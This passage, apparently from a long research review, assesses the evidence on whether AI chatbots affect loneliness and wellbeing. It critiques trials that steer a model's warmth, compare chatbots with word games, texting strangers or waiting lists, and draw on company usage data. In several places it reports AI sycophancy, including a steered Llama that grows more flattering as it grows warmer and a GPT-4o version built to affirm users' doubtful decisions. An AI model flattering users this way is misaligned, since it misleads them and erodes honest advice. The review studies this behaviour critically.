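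Surveillance doesn't establish cause either, because some of those 560,000 people would have become ill even without ChatGPT. A randomised trial could in principle settle this, but it would need about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that an assistant doubled the rate from 0.07% to 0.14%. Few university teams could recruit that many, but a company could enrol them from its own users.

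### Randomising inside the product

A company could run such a trial without assigning anyone a daily chat. If it had a new, warmer voice ready to release, it could hold the voice back from a random tenth of users for six months, then send the same loneliness questionnaire to them and to a random sample of everyone else. Or it could stagger the release, giving the voice to another random quarter of users each month. In the second month, half the users, chosen at random, would have the voice and half wouldn't. Staggering is easier to justify to customers, but the comparison ends when the last group gets the voice, so it is better for measuring quick changes in mood than slow changes in friendship.

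Both designs preserve ordinary use, since people can ignore the new voice or talk to it as much as they like. But the people who ignore it dilute the measured effect. If only 10% of people try the voice and it makes them 0.1 SD lonelier, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.01 SD. Detecting that with 80% probability takes about 157,000 completed questionnaires per group, so if one person in 20 answers, the company has to ask more than 3 million people per group. If the trial included only people who already use voice, and half of them tried the new one, the effect would be 0.05 SD and about 6,300 completed questionnaires per group would be enough.

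Facebook ran the best-known experiment of this kind on emotions. For a week in 2012, it changed how many positive or negative posts appeared in the feeds of about 689,000 users, then counted the emotional words in what they wrote. The effects were tiny, and emotional words are a poor measure of wellbeing. People remember the experiment for the anger it caused when the results came out in 2014, because Facebook had not asked the users for permission.

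Phang and colleagues argue that companies should tell users about any experiment on emotional wellbeing and let them opt in, particularly if it looks for harm. People who agreed to use a product haven't agreed to answer research questions about whether it makes them lonely. This is true even though companies already release new voices to everybody without asking, and releasing one to half the users and measuring the result is arguably better, since somebody might learn that the voice is harmful. Asking for consent is also feasible. A company could invite users to join a research panel and randomise only those who accept. The comparison would remain fair, although the results would describe the kind of person who joins panels.

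### Outages and withdrawn models

An outage can serve as a natural experiment because it cuts off everyone for a few hours, at a time that has little to do with any one user's mood. Researchers who already send a panel short daily surveys could compare answers during the outage with answers from the same hours on other days, to find out whether people felt distressed, phoned a friend or opened a rival app. A few hours without access is too short to affect loneliness, but it may be a good test of dependence.

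A model's withdrawal lasts longer but usually affects all its users at once. In April 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree), and in August it released GPT-5, which some users found less personable. Time spent in the app fell that year, but *ChatGPT's mobile app is seeing slowing download growth and daily use* notes that Apptopia's figures were already falling before these changes, so the colder manner may not explain the decline.

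A comparison group helps with this problem. Suppose devoted users of a withdrawn model go from 45 to 47 on the 20-to-80 loneliness scale, while users of other models go from 41 to 42. Subtracting the second change from the first gives an estimated effect of one point. This assumes that both groups would have changed equally if the model had stayed. Researchers can partly check that assumption by seeing whether the groups' scores moved together in earlier months, provided they started measuring well before the withdrawal.

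### Who gets to study the data

Companies have a reasonable case for keeping conversations private. People tell assistants about illnesses, debts and affairs, and removing names may not hide their identities. In Signals, its public programme of usage statistics, OpenAI (2026) publishes only figures for large groups and adds small random errors so that nobody can identify individuals. It also leaves out under-18s and people who have opted out of having their chats used for training. Those who opted out may well have the most private conversations.

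The companies can also act on what they find. Anthropic changed Claude's training after finding that it was too agreeable in 25% of conversations about relationships, and the rate in relationship guidance was half as high in Claude Opus 4.7 as in the previous model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company cut undesirable responses by 65–80% with help from more than 170 mental health experts. These results show changes in what the assistants write, but they don't show that users are better off.

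The company chooses the sample, the definitions and what to publish, and it has a financial stake in the results. Axios points out that the growth in personal use could help OpenAI's advertising business. That gives OpenAI little reason to look for evidence that personal use is bad for people. Its figures may still be right, and it did publish the link between heavy use and worse outcomes. OpenAI and MIT registered the analysis for their trial in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results. OpenAI has also released its classifier questions for others to use.

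Regulators can order companies to share information, and researchers can ask users for their data. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to provide information, as The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reports. *When Chatbots Accommodate* draws on 553 conversations donated by users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, and it warns that people choose which ones to share. Karnam and colleagues reduced this problem by having people request their whole history, as European data protection law entitles them to, and paying them $5 to donate it. Most of those conversations took place before the participants had heard of the study, so knowing about it could not have changed what they wrote.

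That makes donated histories the best independent record of ordinary use, but they are expensive to collect in large numbers. If researchers found no cases of a harm among 300 donors, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, by the rule of three. To study rarer harms, outside researchers still depend on the companies.

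## The Oxford and AI Security Institute trial: randomising the AI's warmth

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants largely chose how long to chat, so lonelier people could end up chatting for longer. Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, instead assigned how hard the AI tried to build a relationship with the user.

### Setting the dose

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers before producing each word. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at one layer. If *h* stands for the activations and *v* for the steering vector, the model carries on with

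*h* + λ*v*

where λ is a multiplier that the researchers choose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = 1 the researchers add one full copy of the vector, which makes the model warm and chatty, and at λ = −1 they subtract one, which makes it cold and formal. They can also choose any value in between, so λ works rather like milligrams of a drug.

To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues had three language models write 5,510 test cases that contrasted warm behaviour with cold. They then adjusted *v* until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely. They used Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model whose internals anyone can download and alter.

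The trial steered Llama instead of instructing it to be friendly, which would have been simpler, because users can talk a model out of its instructions. In simulated chats, when a user asked for a less personal manner, models given written instructions dropped about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered Llama moved by less than a quarter of a point. That test used steering multipliers (λ) of 1.5 and −1.5, but the trial used nothing stronger than 1 in either direction, so its participants may have been able to shift the dose more easily. Llama with no steering moved by more than four points, so a participant assigned λ = 0 could change the dose just by asking. Partly for this reason, the main comparison leaves out zero and sets the two warm levels against the two cold ones.

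Before the trial, 297 people took part in a calibration study to check that users perceived the AI's warmth as intended. Each read three finished conversations at different values of the multiplier λ and then had a live conversation. They rated the AI on its coherence and on scales such as cold to warm and robot-like to human-like. Perceived warmth rose roughly linearly with λ, and coherence barely changed between −1 and 1. Outside that range the replies showed signs of getting worse, so the trial used −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Without this check, a low rating for the warmest AI might only have reflected incoherent replies.

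The vector that made the model warmer also made it more sycophantic. The model's average score on a test of sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5.

The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of the five doses, emotional or political topics, and an AI that did or didn't remember earlier chats, giving 20 combinations with about 100 people in each. Participants chatted for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, picking each day's subject from a list of 25. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session with the AI and answered the wellbeing questions again about a month later.

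About 90% of the 2,028 participants finished the trial, compared with 39% in the MIT and OpenAI trial, and dropout rates were similar across doses. Differential attrition is therefore much less of a worry here.

### Appeal and attachment

The table compares the two warm levels with the two cold ones. Where participants answered a question more than once, the table uses their average over the month. All scales run from 0 to 100.

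| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI is | +7.4 |
| How likeable it is | +5.4 |
| How helpful it is | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's chats end | +6.0 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Appeal and attachment rose from the cold levels up to λ = 0.5, then dipped at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. They also had GPT-4.1 grade the warmth of replies from 100 models and found that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as their Llama at λ = 0.28. Assistants had been getting warmer each year, towards the level that participants liked most.

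In the first session, participants rated the warm AI 11 points more engaging than the cold one. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. About half of the narrowing came from people tiring of the warm AI, which psychologists call habituation. Its rating fell by 0.17 points a session. The rest came from the cold AI's rating, which rose by 0.19 points a session. Over the 19 steps from the first session to the last, these two changes together close the gap by about 7 points.

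Forced exposure helps measure this. In ordinary use, people who get bored with an assistant stop opening it, so the average rating among the remaining users can rise even while each person's liking falls. In this trial, most of the bored participants kept using the assistant because they were paid to. The result also matters to developers, who often train models on people's ratings of single conversations. Kirk and colleagues argue that such ratings overstate how much people will like a warm manner after a month of it.

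Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose over the month at every dose, and slightly faster with a warmer AI. But most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the AI, so much of it may be a reaction to the study ending. Over the same month, participants' ratings of how understood they felt by the AI fell by an average of 1.7 points a week.

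At the end, participants could say goodbye to the AI or simply leave. They were paid the same either way, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Those who said goodbye (44%) had reported far more sadness than those who left. The measure is a good idea because it doesn't depend on a rating, but the results are hard to interpret. People with the coldest AI also said goodbye quite often, perhaps because they were curious what it would do, and the warm and cold groups didn't differ significantly overall.

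Topic mattered as well as warmth. People assigned emotional subjects scored 8.6 points higher on reliance on the AI than those assigned politics, and the gap widened during the month. The AI's memory of past chats made little difference to most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed it.

### What the null result on wellbeing rules out

Before and after the four weeks, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health.

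Emotional health was the same with a warm AI as with a cold one (difference 0.00 SD, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). Another version of the paper reports a difference of −0.02 SD and a wider interval, from −0.10 to 0.06, so the null result may be a little less precise than it first appears.

If the narrow interval is right, making an assistant warmer changes average emotional health by at most 0.05 SD in either direction over a month of short daily chats. A difference of that size would move someone from the middle of a ranking of a hundred people to about 52nd place. An effect this small counts against both the hope that a friendlier assistant would cheer people up and the fear that it would quickly make the average user depressed.

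But everyone in this comparison was talking to an AI, so the result says nothing about whether chatting itself helps or harms.

The average can also hide harm from one level of warmth. If the moderately warm AI, which people grew most attached to, lowered emotional health by 0.1 SD and the other levels had no effect, averaging the two warm levels would halve the effect to 0.05 SD, at the edge of the interval. As in the MIT and OpenAI trial, a small average can also hide serious harm to a few people. The Oxford trial would not detect harm that takes longer than a month to build up.

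The narrow interval also doesn't apply to loneliness, which belongs mainly to the social health score. In the version of the paper with the wider interval, the estimated effect of warmth on social health is 0.05 SD, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.13. Zhao and colleagues report a coefficient of −0.10 for the effect of two weeks without AI assistants on loneliness. If that coefficient is in SDs, the interval for social health is too wide to rule out a positive effect of the same size.

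Conversation topics did make a small difference in that version. After a month, people who had discussed emotional subjects had emotional health 0.09 SD worse than people who had discussed politics. The comparison is a little odd, since the AI in the political group was instructed to argue for one side of each issue. People might feel better after arguing about the NHS than after going over their own worries, whether with a chatbot or a person.

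### One extra case per 23 people

The figure most likely to alarm a reader is the number needed to harm, which doctors use to describe side effects. It is the number of people who must receive a treatment for one extra person to be harmed:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with treatment − risk without)

Kirk and colleagues applied it to a pattern they call decoupled dependency. For each participant, they estimated the trend in daily liking of the AI and the trend in sadness at the end of each week. They counted anyone whose liking fell while their sadness rose as a case. Warm AI multiplied the odds of being a case by 1.28.

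Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 21% of people with a cold AI are cases, their odds are 0.21 / 0.79, or 0.266. Multiplying by 1.28 gives 0.340, and converting back gives a risk of 0.340 / 1.340, or about 25%. The difference is 4.4 percentage points, and 1 / 0.044 is about 23. So for every 23 people who get a warm AI instead of a cold one, one extra person shows the pattern. (The other version of the paper has an odds ratio of 1.32 and a number needed to harm of 20.)

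This estimate is imprecise. With about 800 people in each group, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 8.5 percentage points, or from one extra case per several hundred people to one per 12. The researchers also tested only whether warm AI increased the pattern, which is an easier test to pass than one for a change in either direction.

A bigger problem is that only the direction of each trend determines who counts as a case, whereas doctors normally use the number needed to harm for events such as strokes. A woman whose liking for the AI falls from 80 to 78 while her sadness rises from 5 to 8 is a case, but a man who starts at 90 for sadness and likes the AI more every week isn't. If both trends went up or down at random, a quarter of participants would be cases. The actual share was 23%, and it was about 21% even with an AI built to be cold and formal.

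Habituation could also produce much of the difference between warm and cold AIs. Sadness rose for about 68% of all participants. If that share were the same in both groups, and 37% of those people came to like a warm AI less compared with 31% for a cold one, that would produce the whole gap between 21% and 25%. The daily ratings already show that people tire of the warm AI and grow to like the cold one, so the profile would be the same finding under a more alarming name. Sadness did rise a little faster with warmer AI, so habituation probably isn't the full explanation.

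Kirk and colleagues also ran an analysis that didn't count cases. They subtracted each person's trend in liking from their trend in sadness and compared the group averages. The gap was 0.44 to 0.65 SD larger in the groups closest to AI companionship. This is better evidence than the case counts that liking and wanting diverge, but it still doesn't show that anybody was worse off, and habituation contributes to this measure as well.

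Some descriptions of the trial go further than the data. Gausen (2025) refers to "addiction-like patterns" in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a summary of a talk on the AI Security Institute's research. Addiction normally involves continuing a behaviour despite damage to one's health or livelihood, and the trial found no such damage on average. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that reviewers examined 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies fell short of showing true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

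So a clinical measure of harm isn't appropriate for the "dependency" profile. The questions about depression and anxiety that participants answered before and after the trial would have been a better basis for one. One extra person per 23 crossing a recognised threshold for depression would be a serious finding, while the same number showing two mildly diverging trend lines may not be.

### Testing the dose-response design

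Because Kirk and colleagues assigned the dose at random, the differences between warm and cold AI are causal. The exact shape of the dose-response curve is less certain. For most outcomes they fitted a cubic:

outcome = *a* + *b*λ + *c*λ² + *d*λ³

A cubic has four coefficients and the trial had five doses, which leaves one degree of freedom, so the curve will pass close to almost any five averages. The team originally planned only to compare warm with cold. They added the curve after seeing that the pattern wasn't a straight line, but they also reported the planned comparison and checked the main findings with an analysis that treated the five doses as separate groups.

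It is therefore fairly safe to say that people preferred λ = 0.5 to λ = 1. The trial tested no other dose between 0 and 1, so the exact location of the peak is unknown. If appeal has a single peak, and 0.5 was the best of the five doses, the real peak could be at 0.3 or 0.7. The typical 2025 model is at 0.28, and the trial can't show whether such a model is just short of the most appealing dose or already at it.

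Conversations also followed a schedule. Participants could pick a subject from the menu, but couldn't skip a week or talk for as long as they liked. Fixing everyone's sessions at 5 to 10 minutes hides most of any harm that a warm AI might do by keeping people talking, as adjusting for minutes does in the MIT and OpenAI trial. The null result on emotional health is best read as the effect of warmth with time held roughly constant. Participants also had weekly tasks, including a conversation with the AI about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, which few people would seek out.

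Kirk and colleagues point out that their model was much smaller than the ones behind popular assistants. They needed an open model because steering requires access to the activations. Participants may have disliked the warmest version because a small model expresses affection clumsily, for example by claiming experiences it can't have had. A better model might remain appealing at higher steering strengths, in which case the dip at λ = 1 would reflect Llama's limitations rather than people's preferences. OpenAI or Anthropic could repeat the trial on their own models, but outside researchers could not steer those models.

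Kirk and colleagues recruited the one-session and month-long groups from the same pool, but did not randomly assign people between them. People who sign up for 20 sessions may differ from those who sign up for one, perhaps by having more free time or liking AI more. Of those who chatted for a month, 44% said goodbye to the AI, compared with 28% after one session. This could be a sign of growing attachment, but it could also mean that people who finish a month-long study are more willing to do one last task.

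The same weakness affects what is apparently the paper's most encouraging result. People who discussed politics for a month ended up with emotional health 0.16 SD better than people who had only one session, after adjustment for their starting scores. The group that had emotional conversations showed no such gain. The researchers therefore suggest that emotional conversations are more a missed opportunity than a direct harm. But 0.16 SD is larger than any effect on wellbeing that they found by randomising, and arguing about UK policy every day seems unlikely to improve emotional health. A difference between the two groups of volunteers is at least as plausible an explanation. With 3,534 people in total, the team could have settled the question by randomly assigning them to one session or 20.

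### Separating flattery from warmth

Sycophancy rises with warmth in the steered Llama, so either could cause its effects. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tried to vary sycophancy alone. They gave three versions of GPT-4o identical instructions on tone and style. One affirmed the user's views, a neutral one set out several perspectives, and the third questioned the user's views. Because models tend to agree with users anyway, a second step removed any remaining validation from the neutral version's replies.

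The longest of their five studies ran for three weeks with 1,364 US adults. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters, four a week. A fourth group had no AI and completed only the first and last surveys.

Over the three weeks, people with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral AI, a difference of 0.20 SD. The sycophantic group didn't spend less time with other people. They also became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. Their preference for friends and family over the AI was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's.

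These results show that flattery matters even when tone stays the same. It's less clear whether the sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it, because the satisfaction question appears to have been part of the weekly surveys, which the group without an AI didn't fill in. If people without an AI would have scored 5.50, the sycophantic AI did no harm and the neutral one did some good. If they would have scored 5.70, the sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction. The neutral AI is also an unusual comparison, because hardly anyone uses an AI at home that has had every trace of validation removed.

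Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the flattering AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends. The neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. Statistically, this narrower gap accounts for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. But the researchers didn't randomise the gap, so something other than the AI could have affected both the gap and satisfaction. For example, someone who fell out with a close friend in week two might feel less understood by people and less satisfied with them, whatever the AI did.

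The word "effortful" in the title comes from a different experiment, in which 592 people each had a single conversation with an AI about a personal situation. Those who got the sycophantic version expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand would take 0.18 SD more effort. They were predicting a conversation they hadn't yet had, and such predictions can be wrong.

The topics probably make the effects look larger than they would be in everyday life. The researchers wrote the prompts around doubtful decisions, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so that agreeing with the user could do some damage. This is a sensible way to test whether flattery can have an effect, but most people use an assistant mainly for other things, such as getting a spreadsheet formula, which give it fewer chances to flatter them.

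Dropout was fairly low. Among people with an AI, 15.7% failed to complete all 12 sessions, and 10% of those without one missed a survey. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference across conditions, with a chi-squared statistic of 2.05 and a *p*-value of 0.36. Those figures match a test of three groups, not four, so the test seems to have covered only the AI versions. It therefore supports comparing sycophantic with neutral AI, but not comparing either with no AI. By a rough calculation, 15.7% and 10% do differ significantly in groups of this size, although missing one chat in 12 is a much smaller lapse than missing a final survey.

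The two trials had different results on how a relationship with an AI develops. In the Oxford trial, people felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, and the decline was faster with a warmer AI. In the later trial, people with the sycophantic or neutral AI felt slightly more understood over time, and the increase was faster with the sycophantic one. Differences in the questions and their timing may explain some of this. Kirk and colleagues included feeling connected to the AI in their measure and asked once a week, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked after each conversation. GPT-4o may also be better than a steered Llama at seeming to understand.

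Any company that lets users choose their assistant's personality has reason to care which pattern is more typical. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three versions for three exchanges each, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Many of them would choose differently after a month if people tire of flattery as they tired of warmth in the Oxford trial, but they may never want to switch if they feel better understood every week.

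## Trials that compared a chatbot with other activities

To test whether people would be better off doing something else with their time, a trial needs a comparison group that does that instead. Comparing a warm AI with a cold one, or a flattering one with a neutral one, can't show this. The result also depends heavily on the activity chosen. For example, the same chatbot could look useless compared with a phone call, harmless compared with a crossword and helpful compared with doing nothing.

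### Ten minutes of word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle on the New York Times website or app. Both groups had to spend at least ten minutes a day on their task for 21 days. Because both tasks involve typing alone on a device, the comparison cancels out the effects of joining a study, having a daily routine and looking at a screen, and isolates the effect of spending those minutes on a chatbot instead of a word game.

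The trial strictly enforced exposure. Participants took time-stamped screenshots at the start and end of each session, and a researcher checked them within 12 hours. Participants who completed fewer than four days in a week could lose their place. They received $110 in base pay, plus a $10 bonus for a full week. Both groups averaged 6.6 days a week.

The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, measured with a questionnaire about friendships, family and belonging. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14 (about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5), but not on day 21. Chatting may have reminded people of what they were missing. The difference could also be due to chance, because measuring five outcomes on three or four days each allows up to 18 comparisons, and about one in 20 will look significant even when there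 is no real effect.

Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on a correlation within the Replika group. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also said that it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better. But nobody randomised how humanlike Replika seemed, and people who enjoy the app may rate it highly on both questions. The correlation also appeared among people playing word games, though it was weaker (0.33, against 0.52 for Replika), so part of it probably reflects how people fill in questionnaires. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike didn't score significantly higher or lower on social health.

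Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked participants whether they had continued their activity without being paid. Of the 65 people in each group who answered, 40 (62%) had kept playing the games and 14 (22%) had kept chatting with Replika. At the four-week mark, 26 people were still playing and six were still chatting.

This is the part of the trial closest to ordinary use, and it is evidence against the fear that three weeks with a companion chatbot will hook the average person. But word games are a demanding comparison, because their makers also want people to come back every day and some participants may have been playing Wordle for years. Players often compare scores with friends or family, so the games may not be as solitary as the researchers intended.

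### The smallest effect a trial can detect

A null result is informative only if the trial could have found an effect of a size worth caring about. With *n*₁ people in one group and *n*₂ in the other, the smallest effect that a trial can reliably detect, in SDs, is roughly

2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

The square root is the standard error of the difference between the groups, and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A difference usually counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all trials would, by chance, measure a smaller difference that wasn't significant. The true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for 80% of trials to detect it.

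For 183 people split evenly, the formula gives 0.41 SD. Guingrich and Graziano analysed only the people who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with word games, which raises the figure to 0.45 SD.

That is a big effect, enough to move someone from the middle of a loneliness ranking of a hundred people to about 67th place. If Replika made people 0.1 SD lonelier than word games do, a trial of this size would have only about a one in ten chance of detecting the difference. The null result therefore makes a large change over three weeks unlikely, but it is compatible with a modest harm or benefit.

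The researchers could have done better with the same people. If an analysis adjusts for starting scores, the smallest detectable effect shrinks by a factor of

√(1 − *r*²)

where *r* is the correlation between starting and final scores. At a correlation of 0.8 the factor is 0.6, which would bring 0.45 SD down to 0.27 SD. Guingrich and Graziano instead compared the groups' scores with rank tests, which don't adjust for where people started. The MIT and OpenAI trial could detect much smaller differences in loneliness, partly because it was larger and partly because starting scores predicted final scores so well.

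### A stranger or a journal

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) compared a chatbot with another person. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), they randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student they didn't know. Others chatted with "Sam", a chatbot the team designed to behave like a caring friend, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal.

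Afterwards, only the students who had texted a person reported being less lonely, and chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did. Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, so the chats seem to have helped briefly without changing how lonely they felt two weeks later.

404 Media reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a person. That percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on where the scale starts. If the students began at 42 on a scale from 20 to 80, a 9% fall would be 3.8 points. Guingrich and Graziano scored the same kind of questionnaire from 0 to 60. On that scale, the same students would begin at 22, and a 3.8-point fall would be 17%.

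If both groups improved, the fall within one group is larger than its advantage over the other. Gizmodo's *Lonely people are better off texting strangers than messaging a chatbot* reports that the chatbot users showed some improvement too. A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. For example, a fall of 0.25 SD might be significant and a fall of 0.15 SD might not be, but the groups would differ by only 0.1 SD.

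With about 99 students in each group, the formula gives a smallest detectable difference of 0.40 SD, or 0.24 SD after adjusting for starting scores that correlate at 0.8 with final ones. The texting group may provide less information than its size suggests, because two participants who become friends by texting each other will probably both feel less lonely. If partners' results correlate at 0.2, 99 students in pairs provide about as much information as 82 independent students (99 / 1.2).

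Li suggests that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to show empathy in return to a person. This explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't randomise reciprocity. A new student may also feel less lonely just from knowing one more person on campus.

Comparing a chatbot with a stranger suits a university deciding whether to give new students a chatbot or pair them up. The comparison is less relevant to somebody who talks to ChatGPT at midnight and might otherwise be scrolling through videos. Dunn also notes that students have many chances to meet people, and that a chatbot might do more for isolated older adults.

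The journal is an easier comparison, but it takes less effort than the chats. Students exchanged about eight to ten messages a day with Sam, while writing one sentence in a journal takes a minute. If Sam had reduced loneliness more than the journal, the extra time and attention could have explained it. Since it didn't, the difference in effort matters less for the loneliness result than for the mood result.

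After the trial, students who had texted a person were the most likely to continue their task, followed by those who had used the chatbot and then those who had kept a journal. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, chatbot users were the least likely to continue. Whether a chatbot looks habit-forming depends on the comparison activity, as does its effect on loneliness.

### An app that arrives six weeks later

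Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, compared using a chatbot app with no new activity. They randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US colleges to get the Flourish app immediately or to join a waiting list for six weeks. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, runs on OpenAI's models, talks to users about their mood and suggests exercises such as writing down three good things or paying someone a compliment.

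The researchers told the students with the app to try to use it at least two days a week. Students received course credit for completing surveys, whether or not they opened the app, so their use was closer to ordinary use than in the trials that paid for daily chats. Cachia and colleagues report an average of 3.49 days a week, but their figures for each fortnight (5.85, 4.58 and 5.46 days) average only about 2.65 days a week. Both sets rely on numbers that students copied from the app into a survey. Only 43% met the two-day minimum throughout, and about a quarter didn't use the app at all in the last fortnight. The results are intention-to-treat effects, so they include these students.

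At week 6, students with the app scored 0.33 SD higher on positive affect (feelings such as being calm, happy or lively) than those on the waiting list. On a scale from 3 to 9, loneliness fell from 5.58 to 5.10 with the app and from 5.60 to 5.40 on the waiting list, a difference of 0.28 points, or about 0.17 SD. The app group also did better on belonging, resilience, mindfulness and flourishing. But the *p*-values for these four outcomes and for loneliness were all between 0.03 and 0.05, so several of these results might not have been significant in a slightly different sample of students. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative emotions.

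The gain in positive affect is less straightforward than it sounds. These are the average scores on a scale from 0 to 36:

| Group | Start | Week 6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | 18.93 | 19.38 | +0.45 |
| Waiting list | 18.48 | 17.21 | −1.27 |

At the final measurement, the app group was 2.17 points (0.33 SD) ahead of the waiting group, but it was already 0.45 points ahead before anyone had the app. Subtracting that initial difference leaves an effect of 1.72 points, or about 0.26 SD. Roughly three-quarters of that effect comes from the waiting group getting worse.

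Cachia and colleagues describe part of this pattern as "buffering", meaning that the app protected students from a decline as midterms and deadlines arrived. That may well be right, but the waiting group may have declined partly because they were on a waiting list.

Two of the trial's six authors are employees and board members of the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it. The other three, who recruited the students and collected the data, report no conflicts of interest. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data and code, but it chose to compare Flourish with a waiting list, which is one of the easiest comparators to outperform.

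### Why waiting lists inflate benefits

A waiting list accounts for regression to the mean, as *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* explains, but not for placebo effects. Students with a new wellbeing app may feel better because they expect to, and demand effects could raise their scores further.

Waiting can also lower the scores of the waitlist group. Some people are disappointed, and others may put off helping themselves because they expect help later. A lonely student who would have joined a climbing club in week two might wait to try the app first.

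These biases add up. Suppose an app reduces loneliness by half a point on a 20-to-80 scale, expectation lowers the app group's reported scores by another half point, and waiting prevents one point of improvement in the other group. The trial would then show a benefit of two points, four times the real one.

Therapy for depression provides the best evidence on how much the choice of comparison group matters. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) combined 333 trials of therapy with some human support. Therapy's estimated advantage was 0.95 SD over a waiting list but 0.63 SD over usual care. The therapy groups improved by similar amounts in both kinds of trial, so the difference came mainly from the comparison groups, which improved by 0.37 SD on a waiting list and 0.64 SD in usual care.

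Cuijpers and colleagues conclude that researchers should avoid waiting lists in trials of therapy for depression. Some of the gap between waiting-list and usual-care comparisons may not be bias, though, because usual care can include antidepressants or other real treatment, which reduces therapy's advantage. If the same ratio applied to Flourish, its effect would shrink from 0.33 SD to about 0.22 SD. But students who sign up for course credit aren't seeking treatment and may not much mind waiting, so the ratio could be quite different for them.

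Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge (2013), in *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*, directly tested the effect of waiting. They sent 185 problem drinkers in Toronto the same personalised feedback on their drinking. They told half by letter that this feedback was the treatment, and the other half that it was some information for the meantime and that they would have to wait four weeks for the treatment. Any difference between the groups would come from what the letter said.

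The groups didn't differ overall on any of the three planned measures of drinking. In an unplanned analysis, 28% of people who thought they had been treated were drinking within safe limits after four weeks, compared with 14% of those who thought they were on a waiting list. Among people who had already started trying to cut down, those who thought they were waiting had about six more drinks a week than those who thought they had been treated. These findings fit the idea that waiting interrupts people who were about to change, but they come from one small trial. *Effects of a waiting list control design on alcohol consumption*, the protocol for a later trial, notes that the effect may be weaker in online studies.

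Comparing Flourish with a waiting list probably makes it look better than it is, by an unknown amount. A third group of students could get an app with the same exercises and reminders but no chatbot. They would also have something new to feel hopeful about, so the comparison would show whether talking to Sunnie adds anything to exercises such as listing three good things. Cachia and colleagues themselves recommend active comparison groups for future trials.

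The same caution applies to Therabot, a therapy chatbot that Dartmouth researchers built. The Mental Elf, a blog about mental health research, describes a trial of 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave Therabot to 106 of them, prompted them daily to use it for four weeks and then let them use it as they liked until week 8. They put the other 104 on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression. That is a change within one group, and regression to the mean may explain part of it, because the team recruited through adverts on Meta's platforms, according to C4TBH's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, and people are more likely to answer such an advert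 in a bad month. If symptoms on the waiting list had fallen by 20%, Therabot's advantage would be 31 percentage points, and users' expectation of getting better could explain some of that. The trial also tested a specialised therapy tool on people with clinical symptoms, so it provides little evidence about how ChatGPT affects people without them.

### Carrying on as usual

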